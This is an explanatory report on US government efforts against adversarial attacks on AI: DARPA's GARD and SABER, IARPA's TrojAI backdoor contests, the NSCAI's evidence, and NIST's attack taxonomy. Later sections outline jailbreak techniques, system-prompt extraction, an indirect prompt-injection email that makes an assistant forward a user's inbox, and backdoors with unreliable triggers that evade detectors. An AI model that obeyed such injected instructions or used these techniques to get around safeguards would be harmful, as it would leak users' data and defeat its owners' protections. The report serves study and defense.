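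Size explains some of this drop, because larger patches work better and the digital patches filled 5% to 25% of the image, while the printed ones typically filled about 2%. But size doesn't seem to explain all of it. Even among patches that filled less than a tenth of the image, the rate of false objects on the detector each patch was made for fell by about half or more, from 80% to 41% on one detector. An attacker who needed the detector to report a suitcase, and nothing else, would mostly have failed with these patches, but one who only wanted to confuse it would have succeeded fairly often.

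Braunegg and colleagues also trained a detector to find the patches, and it reached an average precision of 0.943, where 1 is perfect. A second detector, trained on patches of random noise, scored 0.936. Both had apparently learned to detect bright, busy shapes rather than anything specific to an attack. Their false alarms were mostly colorful objects, and they might miss a duller patch.

DARPA counts the photographs among GARD's products, although the volunteers took them some months before the program's planned start. For *Segment and Complete* (2021), a defense that finds and removes patches in images, annotators outlined the exact shape of the patch in the photographs, where Braunegg and colleagues had marked only a rectangle. With these outlines, researchers can measure whether a defense removes only the patch or also some of the scenery around it.

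Patch defenses had the problem DARPA complained about in 2019. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) tested defenses that clean up an image before the model processes it, and found that an attacker who knows the defense can easily break most of them. The paper also proposed the first certified defense against patches, which comes with a mathematical proof that, for a given image, no attack within stated limits can change the model's answer. Such a proof is the nearest thing in the field to a guarantee, but it holds only within those limits, so a proof for patches up to a certain size does not cover a slightly larger one.

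### How good are the best defenses now?

The most common benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories such as airplanes and frogs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models that were published up to 2024, trained to resist attack, and tested against the same standard set of four attacks. The most robust model on CIFAR-10 was right 93.6% of the time on clean pictures and 75.28% under attack, when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness scale, or about 3%.

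The averages are a good deal lower, especially with more categories.

| Benchmark | Largest change to a pixel | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

On DARPA's first score, the most robust CIFAR-10 model would get roughly 0.76, which would have met the target for the second phase but not the 0.95 for the third. This estimate divides 75.28 by 99.5, the percentage accuracy of the best ordinary model, and assumes that an attack would reduce that model's accuracy to zero. The comparison is generous because DARPA wanted defenses tested on collections as large as ImageNet, and none of these figures involves a printed patch or poisoned data.

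The robust model also makes more mistakes when nobody attacks it. It gets 6.4% of clean pictures wrong, about thirteen times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary model, though the two differ in design as well as training. Bunzel found that papers on robust models rarely report this comparison, so a buyer who reads that a model is 84% accurate on clean pictures can't tell whether making it robust lowered its accuracy by two points or ten. For a system that attackers seldom target, the extra mistakes could do more harm than the attacks.

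### What reached the Pentagon, and what "guaranteeing" did not achieve

In 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, announced that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools and capabilities to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The Pentagon had created that office in 2022 to speed up its use of AI. Turek said the tools could now be customized for military needs, but in the remarks that DefenseScoop reported, he named no weapon, drone or sensor that used them. As an example of the danger, he described a sticker that makes an algorithm label a tank as a school bus.

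Turek called the program's defenses "state-of-the-art", which means they compared well with other defenses, not that they would withstand the next attack. Draper had been franker the year before, when he told the Open Source Initiative that he did not think anyone could come up with one defense that would be perfect forever, since nobody had done so in cybersecurity. He now wanted developers to share one set of tools, so that when someone broke a defense, the replacement could spread quickly. This is a sensible plan for a continuing arms race, but DARPA had hoped in 2019 to escape that race.

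The theory had made the least progress. Cryptographers can estimate how much security a longer key adds. Draper said that defenders of AI had nothing equivalent, that practice was ahead of theory, and that the mathematics still had "a long way to go". Without that mathematics, researchers can only test a defense by attacking it, and the result is only as reliable as the attack.

Draper expected IBM to keep the Toolbox going after DARPA's money ended, and the contractor Two Six Technologies to do the same for Armory.

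### TrojAI and the search for backdoors

IARPA's TrojAI program addressed a different question from GARD's, which was whether an intelligence agency that receives a finished model from a supplier, and cannot see the training data, can tell if someone has planted a backdoor. IARPA announced TrojAI in the same month as GARD and started work in 2020. In 2022 it extended the program from detecting backdoors to removing them as well. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes in detail what worked and much that didn't.

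The program was a series of contests. In each round, NIST and its partners prepared a collection of models, some clean and some with a backdoor. Research teams received a practice set with the answers, wrote a detector to tell the two apart, and sent it to NIST. NIST ran it on a hidden set of models, on machines without internet access, and posted the scores publicly. Because the teams never saw the hidden models, they could not inspect them by hand or tune a detector to them. The first rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, software agents, malware detectors and, in 2024, large language models.

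The two approaches that did best were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it gets much less effective as models grow, because the traces of a backdoor are harder to find among more parameters. Trigger inversion works backward to find a small pattern that can push almost any picture into the same category, since such a pattern may well be a planted trigger. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues judged it arguably the more successful approach, especially on larger models.

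NIST scored detectors in the contests on a scale where 1.0 means perfectly separating backdoored models from clean ones and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.0.

However, NIST had admitted a backdoored model to that round only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The scores varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, but the result suggests that attackers could easily evade detection by using less reliable triggers. A trigger that works four times in five may still be good enough for an attacker.

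The detectors also raised false alarms on clean models because of weaknesses that Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans. If most cows in a model's training images stand on grass, for example, the model may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much as if someone had planted it. A buyer who finds such a weakness can't easily tell sabotage from sloppy training. Detectors also tended to learn the peculiarities of one round and do worse in the next, and a method for images usually needed substantial work before it could handle text.

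One experiment offers some hope of detecting a backdoor when an input triggers it. Researchers recorded the internal activity of 40 language models from the 2024 round and used a very simple test to distinguish inputs that triggered a backdoor from inputs that didn't. The best version of the test for each backdoor averaged 0.935 on the same scale. It worked almost perfectly, at 0.998, when the attacker had trained the model to produce the planted response directly after the trigger, and less well, at 0.865, when the response could come anywhere later. But the researchers built the test from examples that contained the trigger, and a buyer who already knew the trigger would have little need for the test.

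Removing a backdoor is even harder. Several methods reduced the danger while keeping the model useful, but Reese and colleagues write that nobody can be certain a repaired model is clean. They describe large language models as a "security crisis" because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea rather than a fixed phrase. TrojAI did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters, AI agents, or models trained to reason step by step, so it left out the strongest systems now in use. Reese and colleagues recommend a dedicated red team to test AI before anyone relies on it, as the National Security Commission on AI did earlier.

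### SABER turns to attack

DARPA took up the idea of a red team in March 2025 with a new program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which pays researchers to attack the kind of system that GARD had placed off limits. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the program manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said that the Pentagon had no well-developed way to test its AI-enabled battlefield systems for weaknesses. SABER is meant to build a model red team to do this testing in a series of exercises against self-driving ground vehicles and drones.

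SABER's rationale in effect criticizes the evidence that officials had relied on since 2016. Researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model's internals. According to the program page, DARPA's *SABER*, nobody had practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". In 2019, DARPA had told the public that a sticker could send a car through a stop sign. By 2025, it was funding research into whether such attacks work outside the laboratory, which independent researchers had also come to doubt.

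SABER reverses several of GARD's rules. SABER's teams are supposed to develop new attacks, whereas GARD's could use only published ones. GARD also left ordinary cybersecurity to others, but DARPA confirmed in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that a SABER attacker may tamper with the computer on which a model runs. This is more realistic, because an enemy who can break into a drone's computer doesn't need to fool its camera.

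SABER has a single phase of 24 months. Proposals were due in May 2025, so the full phase cannot end before mid-2027. The program covers discriminative AI, meaning models that sort and label their inputs, such as the image recognition that lets a drone tell a truck from a tank. When a bidder asked whether it covered language models, DARPA said it did not.

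## What did the National Security Commission on AI say, and on what evidence?

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 as a temporary, independent body to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, whose 15 members included Jason Matheny and Eric Horvitz. The members approved the final report unanimously and submitted it on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

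NSCAI named attacks on AI as one of five threats to the country and asked every federal agency to prepare for them. Its public evidence was thin, and much of it came from one team at Microsoft. Congress wrote several of NSCAI's proposals into law, but the two main proposals on attacks seem to have had little direct effect.

### AI as the target

*Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, the opening chapter of NSCAI's report, lists five threats that "already have been, or soon will be" used against the United States. In four of them, an enemy could use AI to spread propaganda, target individuals with harvested data, speed up cyberattacks, or engineer pathogens. The other, "Adversarial AI", covers attacks on AI systems themselves.

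The passage takes up a few paragraphs of a 756-page report. NSCAI wrote that companies and researchers had documented evasion, poisoning, model copying, and attacks through ordinary software flaws. It said that because AI systems depend so heavily on data, small manipulations can greatly change their behavior, and any civilian or military activity that uses AI becomes open to attack. It also complained that engineers had treated protection as an afterthought and that the national security agencies had made no uniform effort to provide it.

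A footnote distinguishes three terms. "Adversarial AI" is about what can be done to AI systems, "AI assurance" is the science of protecting them, and "counter-AI" is the science of attacking them. For example, hardening a drone's image recognition is AI assurance, and looking for a way to blind an enemy's drone is counter-AI. The distinction matters because an agency that discovers a new attack can help others fix the weakness or keep it secret for later use.

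Other writers have used "counter-AI" differently. Kumar and Anderson's *AI Security*, an article drawn from their 2023 book on attacks on AI, treats it as a military name for adversarial machine learning in general. In The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI may be the most important AI battlefront*, a former CIA official used it to mean the race to protect AI from manipulation, which NSCAI would have called assurance.

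NSCAI recommended a National AI Assurance Framework, under which all agencies would work out how attackers could target their key AI systems and how to defend them. It also recommended dedicated red teams that would try to break systems and make them violate their own rules. NSCAI wrote that, because few people have the skills for this work, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence "should consider" setting up government-wide red-teaming communities to serve many projects.

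NSCAI's recommendation of a "community" was weaker than a proposal it cited in support. In October 2020, Michèle Flournoy and colleagues at the consulting firm WestExec Advisors had called for one national red team, an independent organization able to imitate a realistic enemy. Unlike an organization, a "community" may have no staff or budget of its own.

### Robustness as a condition of confidence

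NSCAI discussed attacks on AI again in chapter 7, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, this time out of concern that unreliable AI would go unused. The commissioners argued that if systems fail unpredictably, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them.

The first of the chapter's five topics, "Robust and Reliable AI", covers false alarms and missed detections, brittleness at the limits of what a system can do, vulnerability to attack, and bias. The 2016 research plan had used "robust" for accidents and dealt with attackers under security. NSCAI put accidents and attacks under one heading, but then asked for more federal research on "AI security and robustness", as if the two were separate.

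NSCAI also wanted engineers to limit the damage when a model fails. The system around the model should check the model's inputs and outputs and watch for anomalies. A footnote adds that monitoring can itself give spies and saboteurs a new way into the system.

NSCAI found that agencies lacked common metrics for testing whether an AI system would perform as intended. David Martinez had made a similar point to the National Academies in 2019. The commission asked NIST to provide standards, metrics and tools and keep them current.

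"Assurance" has a wider meaning in this chapter than in chapter 1. NSCAI took the term from an international engineering standard, where it means "grounds for justified confidence". Evidence that a camera system works in fog counts as assurance, though it doesn't show whether the system can withstand an attack. An agency could therefore set up an AI assurance office, as the Pentagon later did, and have it spend most of its time on ordinary testing.

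NSCAI left a system's users to decide how much confidence is enough. Kumar and Anderson give an idea of how far AI falls short of the usual standards of computer security. They report an estimate by David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, that an operating system's protection is acceptable if an attack has less than a 1 in 400 million chance of success. They write that roughly half of attacks succeed against machine-learning models built to be robust. The comparison is loose because the two figures assume very different attacks.

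### Less than one percent of what?

In the main text of chapter 1, NSCAI called investment in protecting AI "inadequate" without giving a figure. In a footnote, it wrote that "it has been estimated" that less than 1% of AI research and development funding goes to security, citing Nathan Strout's 2019 C4ISRNET news article, *The 3 major security threats to AI*.

Strout was reporting on a panel at an intelligence conference on September 4, 2019, where Matheny, already a commissioner, gave the figure. NSCAI was therefore citing one of its own members through a reporter, in a footnote that doesn't name Matheny.

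Strout gave no calculation or source for the figure, and did not report whose funding Matheny meant or what counted as security. The percentage depends heavily on whose AI spending is used as the total. DARPA's fiscal year 2024 request for GARD, $10 million, equals just over 1% of the $927 million that the Pentagon put into unclassified AI in fiscal year 2020. The years don't match, but the comparison shows that a single program could push the Pentagon's share past the threshold. The same $10 million would be a tiny fraction of what technology companies spend on AI.

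As a former director of IARPA, Matheny was well placed to make an informed guess. His remark is decent evidence that someone who knew the field thought it badly underfunded. But it is not a measurement, and even an exact share would not determine how much Congress should spend.

Matheny's better argument did not rely on a percentage. Agencies were still adding protection to computer systems whose weaknesses dated from the 1980s or earlier, and he wanted them to avoid spending billions to do the same for AI. He also told the audience that, because of privacy attacks, an agency that trains a model on classified data should protect the model at the highest classification level of that data.

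### Three organizations out of 28

NSCAI also wrote that only three of 28 organizations recently surveyed had "the right tools in place to secure their ML systems". The figure comes from interviews that Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, all at Microsoft, conducted for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). The lead author, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, is also the Kumar in Kumar and Anderson.

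At each organization, the researchers spoke to the developer in charge of machine-learning models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the 28 organizations had more than 1,000 employees. Most were in security-sensitive fields, such as cybersecurity, health care, banking and government, and most were headquartered in the United States or Europe. The researchers left out startups and chose organizations whose use of machine learning was fairly mature. They warned that a sample of this size might not represent industry as a whole.

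All 28 organizations said the security of their AI systems was important to their business, but only five said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular machine-learning software from Google or Facebook was already secure against such attacks. Some organizations that rented their models from a cloud provider expected the provider to handle the problem.

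The researchers also asked each organization which attack would hurt it most.

| Most damaging attack | Answers |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Privacy attacks | 7 |
| Model extraction | 6 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Adversarial examples, digital | 2 |
| Adversarial examples, physical | 0 |

The answers add up to 29, one more than the number of organizations, although each could choose only one attack, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the order. Government documents had used pandas and stop signs as examples of the danger since 2017, yet almost no organization in this sample put that kind of attack first. Kumar and colleagues suggest that physical attacks ranked low because the organizations had no cars or drones. The military has many of both, so its ranking might be quite different.

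NSCAI's "three of 28" is slightly off. When Kumar and colleagues asked 28 organizations whether they secured their machine-learning systems, three said yes, 22 said no, and three gave no usable answer. In their summary, they counted the last three with the 22 and wrote that 25 of 28 lacked the right tools. NSCAI restated this as three of 28 having them. The correct figure is three of the 25 that gave a usable answer, or 12% instead of 11%.

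More importantly, the three organizations that did not answer were all government organizations, and the sample had only four of those. NSCAI was advising the government, but on this question the study provides evidence about at most one government organization.

The study supports the modest claim that in 2020 many organizations with serious machine-learning projects had no plan for attacks on those projects. But the researchers recorded what people told them and did not test anyone's defenses. They also did not count attacks, so the study doesn't show how much harm the lack of tools had caused.

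### Are attacks happening?

NSCAI's strongest claim is that the threat "is not hypothetical", because attacks "are happening and already impacting commercial ML systems". For this claim, it cited a blog post by Kumar and Ann Johnson, both of Microsoft.

In the Microsoft post *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), Kumar and Johnson wrote that the company had seen "a notable increase" in attacks on commercial systems over four years. They gave no figures or baseline and did not define an attack. They also cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that through 2022, 30% of cyberattacks involving AI would use poisoned data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Because this is a forecast of a share, it does not indicate how many attacks to expect, and it is not evidence that any have occurred.

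The commission also pointed to the first entry for a machine-learning component in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. An entry shows that someone found a weakness, but that person may have been a researcher who reported it before any criminal used it.

Much of the difficulty comes from researchers using the word "attack" for their own experiments. Kumar and colleagues wrote in the interview study that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all faced some degree of adversarial attack. For Google, they cited the experiment that Anish Athalye described to the National Academies; for Amazon, a research paper on fooling voice assistants; and for Tesla, an experimental security study. Only the Microsoft example, a chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse in 2016, involved people who meant harm.

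NSCAI's other main source, MITRE's *Case Studies Page*, has the same mixture. It accompanied a catalog of attack techniques that Microsoft and MITRE released with the blog post. Researchers or companies' own red teams carried out eight of the 11 cases it describes. The cases are good evidence that commercial products can be broken, but much weaker evidence of how often people with bad intentions try to break them. They are still an advance on experiments with classifiers that researchers had trained themselves, because they involve commercial products.

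Later writers were more cautious. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), which begins by noting that little was known about attacks in the wild. Microsoft told customers in *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions* (2023) that such attacks "are not common today". That is compatible with NSCAI's sentence, since rare attacks do happen, but the 2021 report gives little indication that they are rare.

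Four of the seven footnotes to the passage on adversarial AI cite work that Microsoft did alone or with MITRE. None of the seven cites an attack on a military or intelligence system. Microsoft sells machine-learning services and security products, and Horvitz, one of its senior scientists, sat on the commission. NSCAI offered little evidence from anyone else to check this work against, though Microsoft's interests don't make the work wrong.

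Elsewhere in the chapter, NSCAI cited the National Academies workshop on AI and cybersecurity, but only to support its warnings about cyberattacks carried out with AI. At that workshop, Wenke Lee and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik had described practical limits on what attackers can do to a model.

### From the January draft to the final text

NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), dated January, two months before the final report, has an almost word-for-word identical passage on adversarial AI, with the same three claims, sources and two recommendations.

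The footnote on terms changed slightly between the draft and the final text. The draft called AI assurance a "defensive science" and counter-AI an "offensive science". The final text calls each a science, but the definitions still make clear that counter-AI is the offensive one.

The commissioners revised other parts more freely. In the same chapter, they replaced a proposed fund for contests to detect fake media with money for DARPA to coordinate research. In the draft of chapter 7, they told the Pentagon to adopt "a sweeping package" of testing processes and methods, but in the final version they asked it to "tailor and develop" its testing policies. They also changed a request for system designs that limit the "worst-case consequences" of failure to one for designs that limit "the consequences", although the worst case matters most to a defender because attackers look for it.

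### What became of the recommendations

NSCAI influenced defense legislation before it published its final report. Kumar and Anderson write that more than 19 recommendations from the final report entered the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021, the annual defense policy law. But Congress enacted that law on January 1, 2021, two months before the report came out, so the recommendations must have come from NSCAI's earlier publications. It had issued interim reports in 2019 and 2020, and in a July 2020 memo NSCAI (2020) described its way of working as "a dynamic approach". Kumar and Anderson don't list the recommendations or say whether any concerned attacks on AI.

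They also connect NSCAI's work to an executive order on trustworthy AI in government, which President Trump signed in December 2020 after NSCAI's leaders had briefed him. The order, too, came before the final report.

The clearest legal response to the final report is Section 247 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Public Law 117-81. According to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*, it requires the secretary of defense to give Congress's defense committees written reports and briefings on the Pentagon's response to NSCAI's recommendations. SparkGov's *4 Key Takeaways from the Passage of the National Defense Authorization Act*, a company commentary, describes the report as annual. The section did not require the Pentagon to adopt those recommendations, and NSCAI, which had closed in October 2021, could no longer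 push for further action.

One recommendation partly corresponds to a Pentagon office. Jane Pinelis, who had led AI testing at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, became the department's chief of AI assurance, responsible for establishing justified confidence that systems work as intended even under attack. Kumar and Anderson write that she had struggled to get the Pentagon to take the problem seriously, and that Congress funded more of this work because of NSCAI's warnings. They give a sum only for the whole defense authorization, so the size of the increase is unclear.

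The National AI Assurance Framework appears to have lapsed as a requirement for every agency. The closest substitutes are voluntary. MITRE developed the catalog that NSCAI had cited as an example into ATLAS, a public list of attack techniques that MITRE was still revising in 2025. NIST drafted its taxonomy of attacks before NSCAI reported and later published it as guidance.

The effect of NSCAI's call for more research is harder to trace. GARD and TrojAI both began before the final report, so the report didn't prompt them. The 1% estimate had no dollar figures behind it, so nobody can use it to tell whether the share has grown.

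The government was slow to set up AI red teams. In *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023), the National AI Advisory Committee, another group of outside advisers, was still asking for a new federal body whose work would include helping AI producers develop methods such as red teaming. Kumar and Anderson wrote that year that agencies from Veterans Affairs to the Internal Revenue Service had taken up the call to adopt AI, but very few public or private organizations had invested in securing it. DARPA did not launch SABER, its own attempt at a red team, until 2025, and the final report on TrojAI was still recommending a red team in 2026.

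## How does NIST classify attacks on AI systems?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks on AI systems in a report called NIST AI 100-2. The current edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by five properties: the type of system, the stage at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also lists defenses against each kind of attack and explains why those defenses are incomplete.

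NIST wants machine-learning researchers and cybersecurity staff, who often use different words for the same thing, to share a vocabulary. For example, security staff call the theft of a secret a loss of "confidentiality", while machine-learning researchers tend to say "privacy", whether the secret is a patient's record or a company's model. Vassilev and colleagues also use "privacy" for both.

NIST's taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the way a model learns from data. It includes reconstructing a model by querying it, but not breaking into a server and copying the model file, which falls under ordinary cybersecurity. It also excludes mistakes that no attacker caused.

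### The five dimensions

The first dimension is the type of system. Predictive AI sorts inputs or estimates values, as a spam filter does, and generative AI produces text, images or other content. In 2025, most industrial uses of AI were still predictive.

NIST's second criterion is the stage of the AI life cycle at which the attack occurs, either training or deployment. Training is more complicated for generative AI because one company usually trains a large general model on internet data and others adapt it to their own purposes. A hospital that builds a chatbot on such a model inherits the model's weaknesses and may add new ones, for example by connecting the chatbot to patient records.

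NIST lists three goals for attackers of both predictive and generative AI systems. In an availability breakdown, the attacker keeps other people from getting timely and reliable service, for example with inputs that make the model use far more computing time and energy than usual. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system produce outputs that serve the attacker. A privacy compromise reveals restricted information about the training data, the model or, in generative systems, documents the model can read. Generative AI adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, in which the attacker, who may be a paying customer, gets around restrictions the owner placed on the model.

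The fourth dimension is the attacker's capabilities. An attacker on a predictive system may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives in use, or may only be able to send queries. NIST's sixth capability, "label limit", is a restriction on the attacker's control over training labels. For example, security companies collect suspicious files from the public and label them with antivirus software, so an attacker can submit a file but can't choose its label. For generative systems, NIST adds "resource control", the ability to change a web page or document that the model will read.

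The fifth dimension is the attacker's knowledge, which ranges from white-box to black-box. Vassilev and colleagues count knowledge of the defenses as part of a white-box attack. They call black-box attacks the most practical and treat white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case.

The capabilities an attack requires show where a defender can stop it. The usual backdoor attack, for example, requires control of both the training data, to plant the trigger, and the finished model's inputs, to present the trigger. A defender can prevent the attack by reliably denying the attacker control of either one.

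### A road sign and an email

Two examples show how the classification works. In one, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs to make a classifier misread them. In the other, an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant to forward other messages to the attacker.

| Dimension | Stickers on a road sign | Email with hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
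| Type of system | Predictive | Generative |
| Stage | Deployment | Deployment |
| Goal | Integrity violation | Privacy compromise |
| Capability | Control of the model's inputs | Control of a resource the model reads |
| Knowledge | White-box | Black-box is enough |
| Attack class | Evasion | Indirect prompt injection |
| NIST identifier | NISTAML.022 | NISTAML.015 |

NIST calls the capability in the first example "testing data control". "Testing data" here means any input to a trained model, including inputs in ordinary use, such as a camera's picture of a real sign.

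Vassilev and colleagues list the sticker experiment among white-box attacks because the researchers had full access to the classifier. Someone without that access could design stickers on a substitute model and hope they also fool the real one. That attack would be black-box even if the stickers looked the same, because the classification depends on the circumstances of an attack as well as the object used in it.

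The email is harder to classify because its goal depends on the hidden instructions. An instruction to forward messages compromises privacy, an instruction to summarize a document falsely violates integrity, and an instruction to carry out an endless task breaks availability. One version instructs the assistant to send the same email to all the user's contacts, which spreads the attack like a computer worm. NIST doesn't specify how much the attacker must know, but a sender who correctly guesses that an assistant will read the message may need to know nothing else about the assistant.

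In a direct attack, the attacker is the person using the model. Banning users who behave suspiciously would not help against indirect attacks, because the user is often the victim.

### Attacks and defenses for predictive systems

Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks on predictive systems into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks.

Evasion is harder against more complicated targets. An object detector examines many overlapping regions of a picture at different scales, so an attacker has to fool it in many regions at once. In cybersecurity, attack methods developed for images often produce files or network traffic that could not exist, because changing one feature of a real program changes others. However, researchers have found single small changes that fool a classifier on most images, and the same change often works on networks with a different design.

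NIST names three kinds of defense that have held up against evasion attacks, including adversarial training and formal verification. Adversarial training is the most general, but it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean data. Formal verification proves mathematically that no change to the input within set limits alters the model's answer, but it is slow and scales poorly to large networks.

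The third, randomized smoothing, makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. If the model labels nearly all the noisy copies of a photograph "stop sign", slightly altering the original can't change the most common answer. The defender can calculate how much the original can be altered without changing that answer. The method typically gives this guarantee for only some inputs, and it too lowers accuracy.

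NIST divides poisoning attacks into four types. Availability poisoning makes a model worse for everyone, so ordinary accuracy checks usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning changes the answers on a few chosen inputs and is much harder to notice. Backdoor poisoning changes the model's answers only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Model poisoning alters the model directly, and researchers have mostly studied it in federated learning, where several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. If five hospitals each send updates to a central server, one compromised hospital can send a harmful update.

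One defense is to clean the training data. A method from 2008 tests each example and leaves it out if adding it makes the model less accurate. This works against crude poisoning but less well against a stealthy attacker, whose examples do no visible damage.

Another defense limits how much any one training example can affect the result. The defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes the majority vote of their predictions. Suppose 40 of 50 models classify an image as a stop sign and 10 classify it as a speed limit sign. Each poisoned example goes into one part and can change only one vote, so the attacker needs at least 15 to force a tie. The drawback is that each model is trained on only a fiftieth of the data.

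Membership inference is a privacy attack that tries to determine whether a record was in a model's training data. A simple version works because models usually make smaller errors on training examples than on new ones. An attacker who has a patient's record can measure the model's error on it and, if the error is lower than the average for training examples, conclude that the record was in the training data.

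The strongest protection for training data is differential privacy, which adds carefully measured randomness to a calculation so that no single record affects the result much. In its basic form, the guarantee is

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it),

where ε (epsilon) is the "privacy budget" and a smaller ε means more privacy. The same limit applies with the two cases swapped. If ε is 0.1, including someone's record can make a given result at most about 11% more likely. But small values cost accuracy, so organizations often choose large ones. Vassilev and colleagues give the 2020 US census as an example, with ε at 19.61. Put into the formula, that value would allow a result to become about 330 million times more likely. The real leakage may be far smaller, because the formula describes the worst case, but the formal guarantee by itself promises very little.

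NIST recommends attacking the model to measure how much of its training data it leaks. A tester can plant made-up records in the training data and check whether they can detect them in the model's output. Differential privacy doesn't protect the model from extraction. Limits on queries make extraction harder, but a determined attacker with enough resources can get around them.

### Attacks and defenses for generative systems

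For generative AI, NIST's main headings are supply chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection.

Supply chain attacks exploit developers' reliance on other people's data and models. Some public training sets are just lists of web addresses. When the registration of a listed site lapses, an attacker can buy the address and replace the content. As a defense, the publisher of the list can release a cryptographic fingerprint of each file so that developers can check that the file hasn't changed, although a match doesn't show that the file was originally harmless. Developers can also download a model that already has a backdoor, and researchers have found that some backdoors survive further safety training.

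The best-known direct prompting attack is the jailbreak, which gets a model to produce output its developer has tried to prevent. NIST distinguishes two main manual approaches. One makes the model's objectives conflict, for example by telling it to begin its answer with "Sure" or to play a character who never refuses. The other puts a forbidden request into a form that the model can process but its safety training did not cover, such as a code or a less common language. Attackers can also automate jailbreaking by having one model write prompts and another evaluate the results.

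Other direct attacks extract information. Researchers used a small, fixed set of queries to recover more than 60% of the hidden instructions that developers had given to certain models. Companies may regard these instructions as trade secrets.

Developers can defend a model during training, test it before release, and filter or monitor its use afterward. Each of these methods has weaknesses. Tests may miss flaws that an attacker with more time would find, and their results apply only to the model as it was when tested. Many filters are language models themselves, so the same input may fool both the filter and the model it protects.

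Vassilev and colleagues report that current models remain highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection and that no defense fully stops indirect prompt injection. They suggest designing the surrounding system as if the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions. In the email example, a developer could use one model to read incoming messages and not let it send any. The hidden text might still lead that model to produce a false summary, but the model could not forward the inbox. This advice matters most for agents, which are models that use tools to take actions. US government researchers have also tested agents for hijacking.

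### Why NIST promises so little

NIST is cautious mainly because defenses for machine learning lack proofs of security. Like Bruce Draper of DARPA, Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with cryptography, which often relies on algorithms that mathematicians can prove secure under certain conditions. The contrast is somewhat overstated, since much everyday encryption depends on the unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. But machine learning lacks even an agreed assumption of that kind, and its defenders mostly adopt methods because they seem to work.

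Many of those methods then stop working. Two researchers bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and another team later defeated 13 defenses. Later work showed that reliably detecting an altered input is as hard as classifying it correctly, although detection had looked easier because a system that recognizes an attack can refuse to answer.

A theoretical result about language models supports the same conclusion. If a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will bring out that behavior. Training that makes the behavior rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. The result doesn't provide a way to find the prompt, and Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing, because testing can make an attack too difficult for most people. They add that developers of dangerous models may also need other precautions.

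Trade-offs are another reason for caution. Suppose a buyer is choosing among three image classifiers:

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% |
| B | 90% | 60% |
| C | 88% | 55% |

These invented figures illustrate Pareto optimization, a method that NIST recommends. Model B beats C on both measures, so nobody should choose C. Neither A nor B is mathematically better overall. A museum that sorts old photographs would probably choose A, and an airport that expects attackers might choose B.

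Vassilev and colleagues cite evidence that making a model more robust to attack can make it less fair to some groups. They also report trade-offs between robustness and explainability and between privacy and fairness. They want researchers to measure all four properties together for each new defense, which would make testing take more resources.

NIST deliberately lets each organization decide how much risk to accept. An agency can therefore use NIST's taxonomy to describe the attacks it is worried about, but not to determine whether a product is safe enough to buy.

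### From the 2019 draft to the 2025 edition

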